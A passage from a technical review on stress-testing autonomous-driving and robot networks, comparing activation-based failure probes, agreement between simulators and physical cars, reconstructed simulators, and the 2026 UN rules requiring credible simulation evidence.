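A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore reran the model four times from each saved moment in the failed runs, with some randomness in its actions. They set the point of no return at the moment after which none of these reruns succeeded. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 with features and 0.65 with ordinary activations, but there were only 25 failures, so the difference could be due to chance. The table shows how the results vary with the classifier's risk threshold for raising an alarm.

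| Alarm level | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm in time | Typical warning before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Part of this success may come from recognising the task. OpenVLA completed 80% of runs on the easiest task and 12% on the hardest, so a classifier that identified only the task would also beat guessing. Rogers and colleagues compared their classifier with always predicting the most common outcome, which is a weaker test than comparing it with a task-only classifier. Individual features have the same problem. For three of the features most closely linked to failure, 29 of the 30 runs with the highest activation failed, but all 30 came from the hardest task, where about 26 in 30 runs would fail anyway. Rogers and colleagues treat the features as markers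 of failure rather than causes.

In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a similar warning system for cars and tested it in closed loop. They recorded the activations of three networks as they drove the 220 Bench2Drive routes. They then trained a probe on 132 of these routes to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a missed red light or stop sign, or a departure from the route.

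The networks hold separate lists of numbers for other road users, the car's own plan and parts of the map. The probe gives each of these elements a risk score ℓ and combines them as

total risk = log(average of exp(ℓ))

A plain average could hide one dangerous pedestrian among many harmless elements. If nine elements score −3 and one scores 3, the plain average is −2.4, which corresponds to a risk of 8%. The formula gives 0.72, a risk of 67%.

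On new routes driven by the network DriveTransformer, the probe's AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for the best rival method, which measures how much the car's plans and commands change from moment to moment. With false alarms limited to 5% of frames, however, the probe warned before 49.7% of failures and the rival before 50.5%. The probe's warnings came slightly earlier, an average of 0.70 seconds before failure instead of 0.63, counting missed failures as zero. For UniAD the gain was clearer, with warnings before 73% of failures instead of 57%.

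Liang and colleagues also tested the trained probe on another 220 routes without adjusting its alarm threshold. It warned of 69% to 72% of failures, depending on the network. So it had learned something that applies beyond the original routes, and it could be useful as a warning system in a moving car. But it doesn't save an engineer any simulation, because the network has to drive a route to produce the activations, and by then the simulator has already recorded whether the network failed.

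A probe could reduce the need for simulation if it worked on recorded images. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on the nuScenes street scenes with VAD, one of the three networks that Liang and colleagues used. To check whether a probe needs the activations at all, they also trained the same kind of classifier on just 24 numbers describing the car's motion, the route instruction and VAD's planned path.

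| What the classifier had to predict | AUROC with activations | AUROC with motion, instruction and plan | AUROC with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan touches the road boundary where the human path doesn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Plan comes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

The activations did predict errors, but the 24 numbers predicted them at least as well, and adding the activations to those numbers brought no measurable improvement. The first row could be misleading, because the planned path is part of the definition of the error. That objection doesn't apply in the same way to the other two rows, where the classifier had no map and no list of other road users. Similarly, Advani and colleagues found that the finished map from a network that draws lane maps predicted errors better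 than the network's activations did.

They used simple probes on two networks, so a better method might extract more from the activations, and they tested VAD only in open loop. But the comparison affects how to read the closed-loop results of Liang and colleagues, who describe no baseline that learns from past failures using only the car's motion and planned path. Their probe may outperform the rival methods because it was trained on failures rather than because it has access to the activations.

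## Whether failures found in simulation occur elsewhere

Closed-loop simulation has mostly been the standard for judging network-only analysis, but a simulated crash matters only if the real vehicle would crash too. Bench2Drive's default controller and the random runs of ACAS Xu showed that simulation can mislead when the scoring is poor or the search is weak. Even when both are good, the simulator's images, sensors and physics can differ from the real ones, so a search may find failures that occur only in the simulator and miss others that would occur only in the real vehicle.

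### One warning system in two simulators

Running the same scenarios in a second simulator is a check that takes relatively little effort. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues did this in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) with PeVi, an industrial system that detects pedestrians in front of a car and warns the driver. An earlier study had stress-tested PeVi in PreScan, the simulator Ul Haq and colleagues used. Borg and colleagues moved PeVi and the search program to Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator.

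In every scenario, a car drives along a straight street and a pedestrian crosses from the right. The search varies the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point (two coordinates), direction and speed. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far. A scenario is "critical" if the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian or within half a second of hitting them. A critical scenario counts as a failure if PeVi doesn't detect the pedestrian.

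The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them critical. PeVi failed in similar numbers of them, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

| Result in the other simulator | Failures found in PreScan | Failures found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| PeVi fails again | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still critical, but PeVi detects the pedestrian | 45 (20%) | 0 |
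| No longer critical | 106 (46%) | 24 (10%) |

Nearly half of the PreScan failures disappeared in Pro-SiVIC because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. They started with the same speeds and positions, so the difference probably comes from how the simulators model motion. PeVi also detected the pedestrian in 45 scenarios where it had failed in PreScan, and failed in 38 where it had worked. When scenarios were moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, no detection result changed in any that stayed critical. Borg and colleagues don't explain this asymmetry.

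Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows to make the PreScan and Pro-SiVIC scenes as similar as possible, but some differences remained. PreScan's pedestrian is a man who swings his arms, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman in different clothes who runs like a sprinter. PeVi also lost about a fifth of the messages that Pro-SiVIC sent it. The team ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, which they think removed the effect of the lost messages.

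The two simulators also suggested different failure regions. In PreScan, the car was driving faster than 68 km/h in 181 of the 229 failures. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed best separated the failures from the other scenarios. The only pattern they shared was that PeVi failed in every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more. An engineer using only one simulator could not have told which of the other patterns to trust.

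How closely the simulators agree also depends on which of the search's three scores is compared. The pedestrian's smallest distance from the area that PeVi monitors differed by no more than about 1 m in 87% of the scenarios moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. The time to collision, which comes from the simulated sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of them. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models. They also recommend testing in several simulators and concentrating on the results that agree.

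### A small car and its virtual copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulator with a physical car, because two simulators can agree and both be wrong. They used the same small radio-controlled car and 11-metre track as in their later work on open-loop testing. They built the virtual track from a photograph of the real one and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's.

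The steering networks DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch were trained separately for the simulator and the physical car, using 30 laps of human driving in each environment. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical car followed a less smooth path and its networks' outputs were more uncertain. Comparing only steering angles would therefore have overstated the simulator's fidelity.

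Stocco and colleagues then altered the live camera images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and let each network drive one lap with each. The table shows the results summed across the three networks.

| Corruption | Laps in each environment | Completed without leaving the track, simulator | Completed without leaving the track, physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
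| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The simulator overestimated performance under blur and lighting and slightly underestimated it under the other conditions. Failures were also more severe on the physical car. In 191 laps it left the track and couldn't return, compared with 152 laps in the simulator.

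Similar totals can hide disagreements about individual laps. A separate count lists 86 successful laps in the simulator instead of 88, and the physical car failed under the same conditions in 25 of them (29%). The physical car failed in 72% of all laps, so many simulated failures would have matched real ones even if the two were unrelated. But the simulator's results were still informative. A simulated failure raised the chance of a real one from 72% to about 90%, based on the totals, and a simulated success lowered it to 29%.

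Deliberate attacks had the opposite bias. Stocco and colleagues used each network's weights to compute a fixed pattern that pushes the steering to one side, and added it to the camera images. The pattern caused failures in 32 of 36 laps in the simulator but only 22 of 36 on the physical car. Chauffeur failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and in none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues think the noise and variety of real images weaken the pattern. If so, the disturbances that Marabou computed for the taxiing aircraft might also be less effective with a real camera than in X-Plane, although Marabou computed a new disturbance for every image instead of using a fixed pattern.

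The study can't establish how much of the gap comes from the simulator, because the virtual and physical cars used networks with the same designs but different training images. Two such networks might fail under different corruptions even in the same environment. Stocco and colleagues suggest physical causes including sudden changes in light, friction, battery voltage and the delay between a steering command and the wheels moving.

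Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated successes to repeat on the physical car. They selected the laps in which the network was more uncertain than in the median simulated lap, measuring uncertainty by switching off random neurons. This selected 42 of the 86 successes, including 21 of the 25 that failed on the physical car. Skipping the other 44 tests would have missed four failures. They estimate that this would save about 13 hours, but at their average of five minutes per test it would save less than four.

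### Combining two simulators to predict a third

*Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to use disagreement between simulators. It combines two general-purpose simulators, called "digital siblings", to predict failures in a simulated copy of the small car. The siblings are BeamNG, whose virtual cars can deform, and the Udacity simulator, which treats cars as rigid.

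1. They train a steering network on an equal number of images from all three simulators. The same network can then drive in each of them, which avoids the uncertainty about different networks in the 2021 study.
2. They search each sibling for roads on which the car drives close to the edge of its lane or beyond it. They sort the roads into cells by the number of turns and the sharpness of the bends.
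3. They run each sibling's roads in the other and calculate the share of roads in each cell on which the car leaves its lane.
4. They multiply the two shares to get the combined failure probability.

For example, the DAVE-2 network failed on a group of roads with three turns in the Udacity simulator but not in BeamNG. The product of the two failure rates is therefore zero, which matches the third simulator, where the network did not fail on these roads. On a group of roads with one sharp turn, the network always failed in both Udacity and BeamNG, so the product is 1, but in the third simulator it failed on half of them.

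Biagiola and colleagues tested three network designs, each with ordinary simulator images and with images that another network had translated to look like real photographs. The table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with the failure probabilities in the third simulator.

| Network | Images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulator | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
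| Chauffeur | Simulator | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | Simulator | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2 | Translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, although for Chauffeur with translated images the difference disappears when rounded. Its average was 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. So it mainly protects against choosing the worse simulator, which an engineer usually can't identify in advance. When Biagiola and colleagues predicted failures from the car's greatest distance from the lane centre instead, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination in all six cases.

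Multiplying the probabilities also discards any failure that occurs in only one sibling. This suits a company that can afford only a few track tests and wants most of them to reveal failures, but it is a poor basis for declaring the other roads safe. The same rule applied to PeVi would have dropped two thirds of the PreScan failures, and nobody knows how many of those would occur on a real street. The third setting in the siblings study was also a simulator, so the study doesn't test how well the siblings predict failures of a physical car.

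### Simulators built from recordings

Most of these simulators use hand-designed scenes. Newer ones reconstruct a real street from camera recordings, often using Gaussian splatting (the small blurred blobs mentioned earlier), or produce the video with a generative model. Their images look much more real, but for testing, the driving network must respond to them as it would to images from a real camera.

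One way to measure this is to let a network plan from real images and from simulated copies of the same scenes, then compare its scores. *RealEngine* (2025) does so with the NAVSIM score and defines the gap as

|real score − simulated score| / the larger of the two

A network that scores 90 on real images and 89 on simulated ones has a gap of 1.1%. *RealEngine* reports a gap of about 1% for a network trained only on real data. But as with the open-loop benchmarks, similar averages don't guarantee agreement on individual scenes, which matters more for finding failures.

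The comparison also covers only positions that the recording vehicle reached. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), reconstructed scenes are faithful within the "captured corridors", the space that the recordings cover. A car that is about to fail may be leaving that space, so the images could be least reliable when they matter most. This may not be a serious problem for small displacements. In Cao and colleagues' pseudo-simulation, a network mapped its surroundings almost as accurately from displaced rendered views as from rendered views on the original path.

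Reconstruction also has trouble with pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* instead generates the images with a world model and shows examples in which pedestrians look better and move more naturally. That would help in testing how a network reacts to people, but a detector may still respond differently to generated pedestrians than to real ones.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares whole drives instead of single plans. It turns recordings of a real street into a CARLA scene and renders the camera images by Gaussian splatting. An end-to-end driving model's behavior was closer to the real reference runs with these images than with CARLA's standard ones. This is the most direct of the comparisons because it includes the effects of the network's own actions, but it covers only one urban scenario.

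*FlowSim* (2026) points out that an image-based simulator is faithful only if its images produce the same internal activations as real sensor data. It therefore simulates a given driving network's activations directly, without generating images. However, it can't reveal errors in the layers that turn images into activations, because the simulation skips them.

Other developers measure realism by training networks on simulated images and testing them on real ones. *NeuralSRender* (2026) trained an object detector on CARLA images, and its average precision on real photographs was 16.7. This rose to 19.4 when a video model made the same training scenes more realistic, but fell to 14.7 when the video model was guided only by the distances in each scene, so more elaborate image generation does not always help. These results are only indirect evidence about testing, because images that are good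 for training can still fail to reveal the cases in which a finished network fails.

### What one car company runs

Research on stress testing often assumes that an engineer can change anything in a scene and run thousands of variations. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at a long-established car company how useful 17 published methods for testing end-to-end driving systems were to them. Sixteen of these methods generate dangerous scenarios, but the company's infrastructure doesn't yet support large-scale simulation with freely chosen scenarios. Many of its scenarios come from driving logs, which its engineers can't fully search or modify, though the company is moving towards tests in which other road users react to the car.

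The company already estimates the probability of rare failures using techniques such as subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten brings the car within 5 m of another vehicle, one in ten of those brings it within 2 m, and one in ten of those ends in a collision. The probability of a collision is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Because each stage starts from the dangerous runs of the previous one, a few hundred runs may be enough to estimate this probability. The practitioners said such methods work poorly when a scenario has many parameters.

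One method calculates the hardest situation a car can still handle. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 19 m to stop, so an obstacle 20 m ahead leaves almost no room for delay. A crash in that test points to a fault in the driving system, whereas braking could not prevent a crash if the obstacle were 15 m ahead.

They were sceptical of a method that uses a network's gradients to alter individual pixels, because it isn't clear that a real camera would ever record such images. They were more positive about realistic changes to lane markings in existing images, which could help trace a bad plan back to a perception error.

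Five of the practitioners also rated 12 open questions about testing. The question of how to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality received the third-highest rating, 4.20 out of 5. The practitioners all work at one company, and other companies may work differently, especially robotaxi operators with large simulation teams.

### A pedestrian who blends into the background

The practitioners also reported that, in practice, their perception system had partly or completely missed pedestrians because of the colour of their clothes, for example when it blended into the background. Song and colleagues don't say whether this led to any accidents. No study has tested the following reasoning about what it would have taken to find the failure in advance.

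A simulator search would have had to vary the clothes and the background together to find this problem. The search on PeVi could not have found it, because it varied only speeds, positions and direction, and each simulator had a single pedestrian. Adding 20 colours of clothing and 20 backgrounds would multiply the number of possible scenarios by 400. The simulator would also have to show colours as the real camera records them, and the small car's results for brightness, contrast and colour suggest that it might not.

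Replaying driving logs would work only if the company had recorded such a pedestrian and somebody noticed that the detector missed them. A proof of local robustness would help little, because a grey coat differs from a red one by far more than the few brightness steps such proofs usually cover. Neuron coverage also gives no particular reason to try a new coat.

A targeted search on the network alone looks more promising. An engineer could take existing pictures of pedestrians, mark the clothes, and use gradients to find the plain colour that most reduces the detector's confidence. This needs neither a simulator nor a recording of the failure, but somebody has to think of changing the clothes. It also doesn't show whether the car would hit anyone. To find out, the engineer could run a closed-loop simulation, delete the pedestrian from the detector's output for as long as the clothes would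 plausibly prevent detection, and check whether the car still stops in time.

### What the new UN rules ask for

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Countries approved identical rules under two agreements, and officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. One agreement lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle produced in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States and China voted for the rules under the other agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. Each country under that agreement has to implement the rules through its own process, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

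The draft set a general standard instead of a list of manoeuvres to pass. As Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises it, a system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. To show this, manufacturers must test virtually, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal. They must also submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitor vehicles in service.

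Simulation therefore counts as evidence, but the manufacturer has to show that it is credible. A proposed amendment from June 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. The simulation company rFpro, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, reports that under the draft manufacturers would also have to estimate numerical error and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results. They would have to explain, for example, the 25 laps that the small car completed only in simulation. European type-approval rules for automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also include criteria for assessing results from virtual tools.

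The GlobalAutoRegs summary doesn't mention tests on the network alone. A manufacturer could presumably include a proof or a gradient search in its safety case to support a specific claim, for example that dirt on the lens doesn't hide traffic lights. It would then have to connect that claim to the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

The rules may also require manufacturers to show that they have tested enough situations. Foretellix, a test-software company with a commercial interest in this reading, interprets them this way in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. By coverage it means coverage of driving tasks and operating conditions, not neurons. The practitioners in the study by Song and colleagues were already working towards such coverage, but had not settled how a company should measure it or how much would be enough.
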